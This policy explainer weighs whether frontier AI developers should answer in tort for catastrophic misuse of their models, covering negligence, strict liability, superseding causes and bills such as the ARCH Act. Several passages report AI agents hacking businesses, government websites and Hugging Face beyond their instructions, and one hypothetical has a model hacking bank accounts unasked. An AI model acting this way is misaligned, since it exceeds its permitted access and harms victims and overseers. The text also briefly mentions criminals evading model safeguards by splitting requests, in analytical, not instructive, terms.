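# Should frontier AI developers answer for catastrophic misuse? Accountability, light-touch rules and the evidence for each

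## What accountability means here, and what an exemption would be

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models write software, explain laboratory methods and increasingly carry out long tasks without help, and criminals can use the same abilities. Legislators, judges, scholars and the companies disagree about who should answer for it if someone uses a model to cause harm on a large scale, with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Some want developers to owe the public duties that courts or officials can enforce. Others fear that new duties and lawsuits would slow a valuable technology, and prefer to rely on existing law. Most of the dispute is American, and much of the law it concerns dates from 2025 and 2026.

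In a hypothetical case, a criminal group buys ordinary access to a commercial model and spends several weeks using it to find flaws in widely used payment software and write code that exploits them. The attack shuts down shops, clinics and banks and does $2 billion of damage, above the $1 billion threshold that lawmakers often use to define a catastrophe. The criminals are plainly guilty, but they live beyond the reach of American police and have spent what they stole. The shops and clinics want compensation. The public wants to know whether the company that sold the access had tested its model for this ability, what it found and how it responded. Who has to answer for the attack, to whom, and under what rule?

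### Misuse and rogue agents

The invented case is one of misuse, because people set out to do harm and used a model to do it. In a rogue-agent incident, an AI system acts outside its instructions and no user intended the harm. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example of each. In the rogue-agent example, a user tells a model to make money, and the model, unasked, hacks into bank accounts. In the misuse example, a company releases a model without checking how criminals might use it, and a criminal uses it to build a computer worm that he could not have built alone.

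The argument over catastrophes is mostly about misuse, but most AI headlines in 2026 were about rogue agents. Since July, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have hacked businesses and meddled with government websites without their makers' knowledge, according to a New York Times article that The Indian Express carried in early October. Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia, the White House adviser David Sacks and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, all endorsed the idea that AI companies are liable when their models do this.

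Their agreement does not show support for liability in misuse cases. When an agent breaks loose during a company's own test, the company is the obvious party to blame and perhaps the only one. In the $2 billion case, the criminals are already to blame, and the dispute is over whether the developer must answer as well. The legal difficulties differ too. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the newspaper that a negligence claim could be hard to build when a model shows a harmful behaviour for the first time, because courts ask whether the company could foresee the harm. Criminal misuse is foreseeable, so the difficulty for victims is instead that the criminals' own choice comes between the developer's actions and the damage.

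### Duties before harm and liability after it

In this dispute, accountability means a duty to the public that someone outside the company can enforce, so a voluntary pledge does not count. OpenAI, Anthropic and other firms signed one with President Trump in late September 2026, promising to add safety measures, but it gave victims and officials no new way to hold them to it.

Some enforceable duties apply to a company before anything has gone wrong. A state can require developers to publish how they test for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents, let outside auditors check their work, or meet set conditions before they release a model. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires certain developers to disclose their safety frameworks, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.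 On 6 July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed a law that also requires large AI companies to undergo yearly independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). Release conditions are the heaviest of these duties. Under the licensing regime that van der Merwe and colleagues describe, a company would need a regulator's permission before developing or deploying an especially risky system.

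Companies owe duties like these to the state. If the developer in the $2 billion case had hidden an earlier incident, officials could penalise it for that even if nobody had been harmed, but the shops and clinics would ordinarily receive none of the money. Their remedy is liability after the harm. They sue the developer in a civil court, and if they win, it pays them damages. Liability also influences companies before any harm occurs, because they fear losing such a suit.

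The two forms of accountability support each other. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that a court will often treat the breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of carelessness, while a company that obeyed every rule can cite that in its defence but may still lose. Several proposed exemptions would change this default by making obedience to the rules a complete protection.

### Negligence, product liability and strict liability

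The shops and clinics would sue under tort law, the rules on when one person must pay for injuring another. Judges made most of these rules, which differ from state to state in the US.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message has to pay, because a careful driver would have watched the road, but a driver who was watching the road and going at a sensible speed does not. Victims suing an AI developer would have to show what a careful company would have done, such as testing the model's hacking ability or watching accounts for signs of an attack, and that this company failed to do it.

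Under product liability, a maker pays for harm caused by a defect in a product's design, manufacture or warnings. If a ladder collapses because of a bad weld, the person who fell need not prove that anyone at the factory was careless. Design claims are harder to win. Dean Ball explains in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* that since the American Law Institute published new guidance for judges in 1998, courts have decided design cases by weighing a product's risks against its usefulness, which comes close to asking whether the designer took reasonable care. An AI model's lack of a safeguard against hackers looks more like a design defect than a manufacturing defect.

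Strict liability applies however careful the defendant was. Someone whose leopard escapes must pay for the injuries it causes, even if the cage was excellent. Courts reserve this rule for a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in a populated area, and they are reluctant to add to the list.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the most detailed treatment of the subject, Ramakrishnan (2026) concludes that only negligence clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. Products liability may not apply, because no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. Strict liability for dangerous activities may not apply either, because judges have generally imposed it on people who use dangerous things and refused to impose it on those who sell them. Ramakrishnan thinks courts would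 be right to refuse a general rule of strict liability for misuse. Under such a rule, if a novice learned enough programming from a model to empty a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet, the developer would pay for the theft even though it had only built a model that teaches programming well. This example has less force against the narrower proposal, defended by scholars such as Gabriel Weil and Renee Henson, to confine strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, because designing new pathogens is a much better candidate for that label than teaching people to code.

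Negligence law mainly covers injury to people and damage to property. It makes a careless party pay for purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances, which matters a good deal for cyberattacks. Ramakrishnan notes that this rule might make it harder to recover damages even when a hacker steals a customer's money from a bank. If most of the $2 billion is lost sales and drained accounts, a court could find the developer careless and still award the victims only a fraction of their losses.

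### When a criminal stands between the developer and the harm

A careless developer pays only for harm that its carelessness caused. The victims must first show that the harm would not have happened otherwise. If the group would have built the same attack with a rival's model or with free hacking tools, the developer's lapse may have made no difference. So uplift, meaning how much more likely a person is to do harm with a model than without it, matters in court as well as in a legislature.

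Courts have long held that a third party's crime can break the causal chain between one person's carelessness and another's injury. Lawyers call such a crime a superseding cause. The standard California jury instruction, which Justia's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* reproduces with extracts from the case law, treats superseding cause as a defence, so a company being sued would have to prove it. A crime ordinarily displaces earlier carelessness as the legal cause, but a misuse suit would rest on an exception in the extracts. Only an unforeseeable crime cuts off liability, and a negligent party may have to answer for a crime if it created the situation that made the crime easier.

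According to the American Law Institute's summary of tort law, conduct can be careless precisely because it foreseeably permits someone else's misconduct. Goldberg and Zipursky (2009), in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, doubt that anyone disagrees with this principle. In their example, a man hands his car keys to a friend he knows is drunk, and the friend runs somebody down.

A frontier developer would struggle to call a cyberattack carried out with its model unforeseeable, because AI experts have warned of such misuse for years and the leading companies have publicly pledged to guard against it. It would have a better chance of ending the case earlier, by persuading a judge that it owed the victims no duty of care. Judges make such rulings to protect ordinary commerce. Courts have ruled that car dealers need not check whether buyers hold a valid licence, even though dealers can foresee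 that some customers will drive badly, and some courts have protected gun makers from suits over entirely foreseeable misuse. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, a 2026 article on harm by autonomous agents, identifies this duty stage as the most urgent point for reform, and a misuse suit must also establish a duty of care.

A developer's liability would therefore depend largely on whether selling access to a model is more like selling a car or handing the keys to a drunken friend. The AI researcher Andrew Ng argued in 2024 that liability should attach to particular applications and never to the underlying model. Ramakrishnan calls it indefensible to say that developers should bear no liability for misuse, but he leaves open how much they should bear. The more a developer knows about what its model can do, the less it resembles a car dealer. If its own tests showed that the model could build such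 attacks, and it then sold access without working safeguards, its position is much like that of the man with the drunken friend. A developer has a far stronger defence if it tested the model and installed the usual safeguards, but a clever group got round them. States have split over gun makers, and they could split over AI developers in the same way.

### The ways to be exempt

The developer could escape answering for the $2 billion by several routes, and not all of them need a new law.

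The simplest form of exemption is a liability shield, a statute that bars certain lawsuits. For example, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Whether it also covers what a chatbot writes is unsettled. No enacted American law appears to give frontier developers their own shield against suits over catastrophic misuse.

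A safe harbour is legal protection that a company earns by meeting stated conditions. Illinois senators considered one in 2026, SB 3444, but the bill went back to committee on 22 May, the last action listed in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Its definition of harm might not have covered a cyberattack that humans direct. The closest enacted law is California's SB 813. It began with what the law firm Pillsbury described in April 2025 as a "certification shield", a defence against certain lawsuits for developers whose systems had passed an approved private check. The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, together with a companion law, AB 1405, sets up a system of independent auditors but does not require developers to hire one. An audit falls well short of giving a company immunity, but it can help to reduce the company's liability under one of the two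 laws, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, exempts developers if Congress does not replace the rules it removes. The Senate rejected one such plan on 1 July 2025, voting 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The main attempts since then have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement. None of these is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Even the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would displace some state disclosure and audit duties, would preserve generally applicable law, which should leave negligence suits unaffected.

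Illinois's audit requirement applies only to large companies, and bills elsewhere set numerical size thresholds. *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes a Utah bill that died this year. It would have applied to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, with the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. If the criminals had used a smaller company's model, that company might not have owed the state a safety plan, an incident report or an audit. It would still have owed the victims reasonable care, because negligence law applies to companies of any size.

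The remaining exemption is legal uncertainty, which is the widest in practice today. The most prominent early suits against AI companies concern teenagers who harmed themselves after talking to chatbots, so they offer little guidance on a developer's duty to strangers whom a criminal attacks. Victims who cannot tell whether a judge will recognise that duty, or treat a model as a product, may settle for little or never sue. But the uncertainty does not reliably protect developers, who cannot rule out a ruinous judgment, so some companies want a statute to settle the matter.

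### What divides the camps

Supporters of accountability want developers to have enforceable duties before harm occurs and to face lawsuits after it, because the companies choose which models to release and know the most about their dangers. Supporters of light-touch rules want few or no AI-specific duties and would rely on existing law, voluntary commitments and one national standard, because they expect heavier rules to hinder innovation by more than the harm they prevent would justify. Supporters of a middle position would protect developers from some lawsuits in exchange for safety duties. The companies disagree with each other. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes* reports that OpenAI backs the exchange in SB 3444, while Anthropic objects that a transparency law should not provide a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

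Their disagreement comes down to five questions.

1. How much do frontier models add to the danger? If the group could have done the same damage without one, duties on developers would prevent little.
2. Can developers prevent misuse, and what do the safeguards cost the honest users who run into them?
3. Do regulation and liability slow innovation, and by enough to outweigh the harm they avert?
4. Could courts and insurers cope with a catastrophe, when the damages might exceed everything the developer owns?
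5. Who should make the rules: Congress, the states, judges deciding one case at a time, or the industry itself?

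## The case for holding frontier developers accountable

People who want developers to answer for misuse usually begin with the old idea that it is fair for a company that creates a danger and profits from it to pay for the resulting harm. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, puts it as "if you break it, you pay for it" (MeriTalk, *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). The idea also appeals to people who dislike regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose administration prefers lawsuits to new AI rules, told Congress in September 2026 that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators liable for what they build (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

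Hawley had in mind agents that hack on their own, but Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston whose work supplies much of the theory behind developer liability, makes a broader argument. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that liability directly addresses the core policy problem of frontier AI, which economists call an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the deal. A developer and its customers share the gains from a powerful model, while the shops and clinics in the $2 billion case never agreed to the risk and earned nothing by bearing it.

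### What a safeguard is worth, and to whom

In a hypothetical case, a developer could spend $200 million a year on a safeguard, such as round-the-clock monitoring of suspicious accounts. This would cut the yearly chance that someone uses the model to cause a $50 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. Expected harm (the damage multiplied by its probability) would fall from $500 million a year to $250 million. Society should want the safeguard because it would prevent $250 million of expected harm a year for $200 million.

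A developer that pays for all of the harm would come out $50 million ahead by spending $200 million on the safeguard, while one that pays for none of it would get nothing back. The safeguard breaks even if a company expects to pay 80% of the damages, or $40 billion of the $50 billion. If the company could pay only $20 billion before going bankrupt, the safeguard would save it $100 million a year, half of what the safeguard costs. On these numbers, it would skip the safeguard even under the strictest law, so the argument for liability is weaker when damages exceed what a company can pay.

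Companies also have commercial reasons to adopt safeguards, since a disaster would drive away customers and investors. But attackers seldom disclose which model they used, and a rival that skips the safeguards can undercut a careful company on price for years before anything goes wrong.

The objection to liability shields that begin at a high level of damage rests on the same arithmetic. Suppose a statute left the developer liable for a $10 million theft but protected it from suits over a $50 billion disaster. The developer would still have a financial reason to guard against the theft, but not against the disaster, where care matters most. Schonander and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, treat Section 230 as a warning. They accept that the platforms' exemption is widely credited with making the modern internet possible, but they blame it for letting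 platforms become sources of disinformation and of harm to children's mental health, and they urge Congress not to repeat the mistake with AI. Platforms owe nothing in return for Section 230's protection, though, so the comparison is a stronger argument against an unconditional shield than against one that a company must earn.

### Who can reduce the danger most cheaply

Law-and-economics scholars often want to place liability on the "least-cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) gives that role to frontier developers. They choose the training data, can test the model before anyone else, and can see dangerous requests as they arrive when they run the model on their own servers.

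Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) find in *Catastrophic Liability* that many AI labs disclose too little about their testing and safety measures for others to verify safety claims or establish liability after harm. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, argues in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) that if only a few companies hold the evidence, requiring victims to prove negligence sets them an impossible task.

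The institute makes a similar point about deployers, the businesses that build products on someone else's model. A small firm that puts a model inside a booking assistant cannot retrain the model, but its contract with the developer may require the firm to pay for harm the model causes. The law firm Dickinson Wright, in *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), describes one large provider's updated terms, which make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

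Developers are not always the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply, however. In the $2 billion case, the maker of the payment software could have fixed the flaws and the banks could have kept better backups, perhaps for less than the developer would have spent. If the developer paid for all the damage, the software maker and the banks might take fewer precautions. The nuclear-style scheme in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* allows for this by keeping a defence against victims who failed to limit their own losses. The claim that developers can prevent harm most cheaply is stronger for a biological attack, because people can do very little in advance to protect themselves from a new virus.

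### Weil's case for strict liability and punitive damages

Negligence law is unlikely to solve this problem, because courts will rarely have figures like those above. A court that did would call a developer careless for refusing to spend $200 million to prevent $250 million of harm, and would make it pay. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his main paper, lists the need to prove negligence as one of two key shortcomings of current law. With a technology this new, there may be no settled precaution that victims can show the developer failed to take. It is harder still to persuade a judge that a company should have spent more on safety research, or should not have released the model at all.

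Strict liability removes that inquiry and also makes the developer pay for the harm that remains after it has taken every reasonable precaution. In the invented example, the safeguard still leaves $250 million a year of expected harm. Suppose the model earns its developer $150 million a year. A careful developer would keep that $150 million under negligence, while strangers would bear the $250 million in harm. Strict liability would require the developer to find a better safeguard or withdraw the model. Withdrawal is good for society only if customers get little from the model beyond what they pay for it, and opponents of strict liability expect them to get a great deal.

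Some disasters would be too large for any company to pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that such disasters account for most of the expected harm from AI, and proposes using punitive damages to make developers pay for the risk before one happens. Courts normally add punitive damages to a victim's compensation to punish outrageous conduct. Weil would award them when a developer causes a smaller harm, which it can pay for, in a way that also risked one of these disasters.

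In another invented example, a weakness in a model's safeguards creates a 10% yearly chance of a $100 million attack and a 0.1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion attack, which would cause far more damage than the developer could pay for. The expected harm from the larger attack is $1 billion a year, and without extra damages the developer would ignore nearly all of it. If a court adds $10 billion to the award whenever the $100 million attack occurs, the developer's expected costs rise by $1 billion a year, matching that expected harm. According to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), Weil would also require liability insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. This would help ensure that someone can pay an award of that size.

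This is the most original part of Weil's proposal and the easiest to attack. The award in the example is a hundred times the victims' loss, and the US Supreme Court indicated in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will seldom be constitutional. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) raises the same constitutional doubt and adds practical ones. Courts would have to find smaller harms that are correlated with catastrophe, juries would have to estimate the correlation, and companies would receive a faint and noisy signal. Weil himself warns that companies might learn to prevent the small incidents that trigger punitive damages without reducing the catastrophic risk, which would remove the warnings those incidents provide. He would therefore allow the extra damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small harm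 would also tend to reduce the large one.

That condition is easier to meet for some kinds of misuse than for others. Monitoring that catches a ransomware gang may also catch a group planning to shut down a power grid, and ransomware attacks are common enough to produce court cases. Biological attacks are so rare that there may be no smaller attack to sue over before a catastrophic one.

### Is frontier AI "ultrahazardous"?

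In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Keith Porcaro (2026) proposes strict liability for advanced AI, the rule that already governs blasting with dynamite. "Ultrahazardous" is an older term for "abnormally dangerous." He wrote in response to the OpenAI agents' breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Porcaro relies on developers' own reports that their models are quickly getting better at breaking into computer systems, that training on security tasks adds to this ability, and that guardrails are imperfect. If some risk remains after every precaution, he sees no reason to treat the activity differently from blasting. Under his rule, the company hosting a model and the person using it might each owe victims the full damages, and juries would no longer have to decide what careful AI research looks like.

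Whether a court would agree depends on a legal test. An activity qualifies if it is uncommon and can create large risks to others even when those who carry it out are careful, as Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?*. Porcaro's version requires the risk to remain even if *everyone* takes reasonable care, and the American Law Institute's current wording also refers to care by all actors. The two versions give the same result for a rogue agent but, read literally, not for misuse. Weil's wording covers misuse, but Porcaro's may not, because a criminal who releases a virus is not taking reasonable care, and if he were, there would be no attack.

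The broader reading has precedent. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves broke into an explosives storage site near Anchorage and blew it up to hide their theft. The Alaska Supreme Court still held the companies that stored the explosives strictly liable, because theft and deliberate detonation are among the reasons storing explosives is so dangerous.

Whether an activity is uncommon depends on whether the court examines using chatbots, which hundreds of millions of people do, or training frontier models, which only a few companies do. Ramakrishnan's point about sellers counts against Weil and Porcaro's argument, because the explosives companies in Alaska were still storing the dynamite themselves, while a developer has usually sold access to somebody else. But a developer that runs the model on its own servers has a weaker claim to be a mere seller than one that has handed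 over a copy.

Whether the doctrine applies also depends on the kind of harm. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally applied it to risks of injury and property damage, not to stolen data or financial loss, and that his argument is no "slam-dunk". The doctrine therefore suits the case of a model that can help design a pathogen reasonably well, but it fits the $2 billion attack badly unless the clinic closures led to injuries. Weil accepts that applying the doctrine to software development would significantly extend the law, although he thinks this would be consistent with its purpose.

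A legislature could settle the matter without waiting for judges. Bryan Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado, notes in a DT Next editorial that lawmakers imposed strict liability on aviation in its early days. Most states returned to negligence once flying became ordinary.

### The ARCH Act

Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would declare by statute that developing, training and releasing frontier models is an abnormally dangerous activity, so a court would not have to apply the common-law test. The Future of Life Institute published it on 24 July 2026 as a model bill for state legislatures.

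The Act covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They become strictly liable when a frontier model causes at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness in at least 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act adds up deaths, injuries and property damage separately over twelve months. It also counts deaths and injuries across all of a company's models, so 100 deaths in unrelated incidents would qualify. The infrastructure clause has no minimum figure. This clause would help the victims in the $2 billion case, because a court might not count lost sales as property damage but would probably accept that closing banks and clinics disrupts critical infrastructure.

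The developer is liable however careful it was, even if the model acted unexpectedly. Liability is also joint and several, so if several frontier developers contributed to the model, the victims can collect the full sum from any one of them without working out whether the company that trained the original model or the one that later improved it is more to blame. The companies then divide the cost according to their share in causing the harm.

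The Act has a separate rule for open-weight models, whose developers publish the model's parameters so that anyone can run and alter it. The developer is strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the model, or of models derived from it, for five years after release. If a stranger removes the safeguards in the third year and sells the result to terrorists who cause such harm, the original developer is liable. The stranger would owe nothing under the Act unless he was also a frontier developer, though other laws would still apply to him. Five years is a long time in AI, and a company cannot recall a model that thousands of people have copied. The rule would probably make developers reluctant to publish their most capable models, which many supporters of open models would consider a serious drawback.

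Deployers, distributors, cloud providers, ordinary users and universities are not liable under the Act, but it preserves any liability they have under other laws. The Act voids contracts that require these parties to reimburse the developer, as well as terms that force victims into private arbitration. These provisions address the complaint about contracts that shift costs to small customers. Victims may sue individually or as a class within six years of discovering the injury.

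Two omissions matter more than these details. First, the Act contains neither Weil's punitive damages nor his insurance requirement, so a company that could pay only $20 billion would still skip the safeguard in the invented example. Second, it has no clause about intervening criminals. The drafters evidently mean to cover misuse, since the institute's summary gives help with a bioweapon as its leading example, but the developer pays only for harm "caused by" its model. A defendant could argue that the criminals' act was a superseding cause of the harm. That argument would be weaker under the open-weight clause, which expressly covers foreseeable harm from any deployment. A legislature that wants developers to answer for misuse should add a sentence with the same effect for models that stay on the developer's servers.

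### Bills that keep a test of fault or defect

The institute also offers states a milder bill that deals with misuse more explicitly. Under Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a frontier model is a product and its developer is the manufacturer, so victims would have to show that the model was defective. A court would consider whether filters and refusals were reasonably robust against foreseeable attempts to bypass them, whether the company monitored use, and whether it tested for dangerous abilities before release. Developers would have to keep their test results and logs for six years, and if they failed to produce them, the court could assume the records would have counted against them. That goes some way towards solving the problem of evidence that only companies hold, without making a careful developer pay. Deployers could also be liable.

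If the developer in the $2 billion case had tested its model, monitored its accounts and installed good filters, and the criminals had still got past these safeguards, it would have a strong defence under the product bill. Its precautions would not help it under the ARCH Act, where its best remaining argument would be that the criminals had caused the harm.

The difference is smaller if courts read product law strictly. In *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, Mark Geistfeld (2026) of New York University warns that courts might treat any failure of a safety measure, such as a filter, as a malfunction because its purpose is to stop harmful output. He calls this a "perfection tax" because companies would pay extra for having tried to prevent harm.

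Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act on 30 September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue developers over defective design or inadequate warnings, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits*. The senators had children and chatbots in mind, and Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car. A broader draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 would let people sue over financial harm as well as injury, according to Stone's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). This would matter a great deal to the shops in the $2 billion case, because ordinary negligence law might not cover their losses.

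The newest proposals respond to rogue agents. On 7 October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act. Stanciuc reports that the draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, which puts it closer to the ARCH Act than to the AI LEAD Act. But Trahan's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, refers to harms caused by developers' "agents", which fits a model acting on its own better than a criminal deliberately using one.

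A Senate bill by Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, sets a lower standard for liability but heavier penalties. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to install reasonable safeguards on an agent they knew, or had reason to know, could hack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. A careful company would avoid liability under the bill, as it would under a negligence standard.

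### Should a toolmaker answer for a criminal?

The main objection to holding developers accountable for misuse is that toolmakers do not normally pay for crimes committed with their tools, because the criminal chose to do harm. A carmaker does not compensate the victims of a getaway driver, and a publisher does not pay when a poisoner learns from a chemistry textbook. If every maker of a useful product had to insure the public against its criminal use, many useful products would disappear or cost far more.

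Supporters reply that suing the criminals will not prevent catastrophes. A person prepared to kill thousands is unlikely to fear a damages claim, and the group in the $2 billion case is out of reach and has spent the money. Existing law will therefore deter criminal misuse too little, as Arnold (2023) told a group of senators on behalf of the Legal Priorities Project, a research organisation. The organisation recommended strict liability for developers whose systems criminals use to attack critical infrastructure or make certain weapons of mass harm. It recommended the same rule for malicious use of stolen models and published weights.

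The stronger part of the reply is that the more a developer can see and stop what its users do, the less it resembles a carmaker. A carmaker cannot see where a driver is going once the car has left the factory. A developer that runs its own model receives every request, can refuse it, and can close the account. It is more like a chemist who serves the same customer every day for weeks and watches what he buys.

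But that reply supports only a duty to use the control carefully, which is a negligence standard. It does not justify making a developer pay when it has monitored accounts, refused suspicious requests and still failed to stop a group that split its work into harmless-looking pieces. To justify strict liability, supporters must rely on the economic argument about the leftover risk, which is persuasive only if the model's dangers are large compared with the benefits its developer cannot charge for. The reply also fails for open-weight models, which their developers cannot monitor or switch off. Supporters answer that publishing the weights was itself a decision to give up control. That argument is fair if the developer knew about the model's dangers, but much weaker if nobody had found them at the time of release.

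A court may soon have to consider the objection in a much smaller case. OpenAI faces a lawsuit over a fatal shooting at Florida State University. According to DT Next's editorial, a victim's widow claims that the suspect planned the attack with help from ChatGPT. A single shooting falls far below the ARCH Act's thresholds, so the widow would have to rely on ordinary tort law even in a state that had adopted the Act. She would need to persuade a judge that OpenAI owed a duty to a stranger whom its customer shot.

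## The case for light-touch rules

People who favour light-touch rules argue that new duties and lawsuits aimed at developers would do the public more harm than they prevented, because a general-purpose model's benefits far outweigh its harms and the law already punishes those who misuse it. They do not usually deny that criminals could do great harm with AI. Some want no new duties on frontier developers, while others would accept a few.

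The Trump administration wants almost no rules for AI developers. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a list of recommendations to Congress dated 20 March, opposes creating a federal body to make rules for AI. It would rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards, and would bar states from regulating AI development. It does call for new duties to protect children. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, also wants a single national standard. Its chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

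Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a House subcommittee that the National Institute of Standards and Technology should oversee the safety of frontier models, with more money and authority if Congress chose (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, 2025). He also said Congress could consider transparency requirements or tailored liability rules. Dean Ball, writing in Hyperdimensional, finds it very difficult to imagine a future with no legal constraints on the companies that build these models, and hopes the constraints will be modest.

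The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they predict that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and they reject policies that would restrict who may build or hold powerful models. But they support transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. California's SB 53 imposes similar duties. The dispute with these writers is therefore less about disclosure than about lawsuits, release conditions and which government should act.

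### Blaming the wrongdoer

The simplest argument for sparing developers is that the person who commits a crime should answer for it. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, applies this argument in *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, which recommends that courts presume users liable for whatever they prompt a model to produce. A victim could overcome the presumption by showing that responsibility clearly lay with the developer, for instance because it had designed the product to commit wrongdoing.

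This would let judges dismiss many misuse suits before the developer had to pay for a trial or hand over its documents. That would help companies facing frivolous claims, but it would also make it much harder for the shops and clinics in the $2 billion case to win, because the evidence that the developer had been careless would be in those documents.

a16z also has an answer to the claim that developers can prevent harm most cheaply. It accepts that they are better placed than users to change a model's design, but warns that many of the available changes would make the model worse for everyone. Suppose an application refuses to produce illegal content but gives in after repeated manipulative prompts. To reduce that risk almost to zero, its provider might refuse whole categories of question or give only generic answers. Honest customers would bear the cost. In the case of hacking, the person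 asking about a flaw in some software may well be the engineer who has to fix it.

The White House wants Congress to write a version of this argument into federal law by barring states from penalising developers "for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". How much this would block is unclear. An ordinary negligence suit might survive, because damages compensate victims and are not ordinarily a penalty, and because the administration would let states keep enforcing general laws against developers. A state law like the ARCH Act, which singles out developers for strict liability, would probably be blocked. Not all Republicans agree with the White House on developer liability. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that Senator Blackburn's draft, released two days before the White House framework, differs from it on this issue.

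Supporters of accountability answer that blame can be shared and that incentives matter. An article in the magazine The Argument predicts that companies liable for crimes committed with their models would "work quite hard" to prevent them. Even a16z leaves room for shared blame, suggesting that any duty of care in a statute should apply only where a developer could reasonably have anticipated the harm and meaningfully contributed to it. A developer that sold access after its own tests showed that the model could build such attacks would seem to meet both conditions.

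The harder disagreement is over who should bear the share of the damages that the criminals cannot pay. a16z prefers several liability, under which each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault. If a jury put 80% of the blame for the $2 billion attack on the criminals and 20% on the developer, the victims would collect $400 million. Under joint and several liability, they could collect all $2 billion from the developer. a16z thinks it unfair to make a company pay for harm that it only partly caused. But if the developer doesn't pay the other $1.6 billion, the victims bear that loss, though they caused none of it.

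### Rules for uses, not models

A related argument is that regulators should focus on harmful uses of AI rather than its development. To prevent fraud, a16z says, the government should prosecute fraudsters, not require every toolmaker to assess whether somebody might commit fraud with its tool. It calls regulating development a "bank shot" that may miss. On the same principle, Thierer would have states police harmful uses through general laws and leave most questions about development to Congress. Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposes blanket AI rules but would have the car regulator write new rules for robotaxis if any are missing, according to CNA's *AI firms should not get regulatory waivers, Nvidia CEO says on podcast*.

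Rules on uses suit harms that occur often and have an identifiable defendant. A carmaker that deploys a bad driving system can be fined, and will take more care next time. Catastrophic misuse has neither feature. Computer intrusion and biological attacks are already serious crimes, so a new rule on use would add little. a16z would give enforcement agencies more money and expertise, which is sensible but would do little about criminals beyond the reach of American police. In the $2 billion case, the criminals bought access from the developer, so no hospital, bank or other regulated business stood between them and the model.

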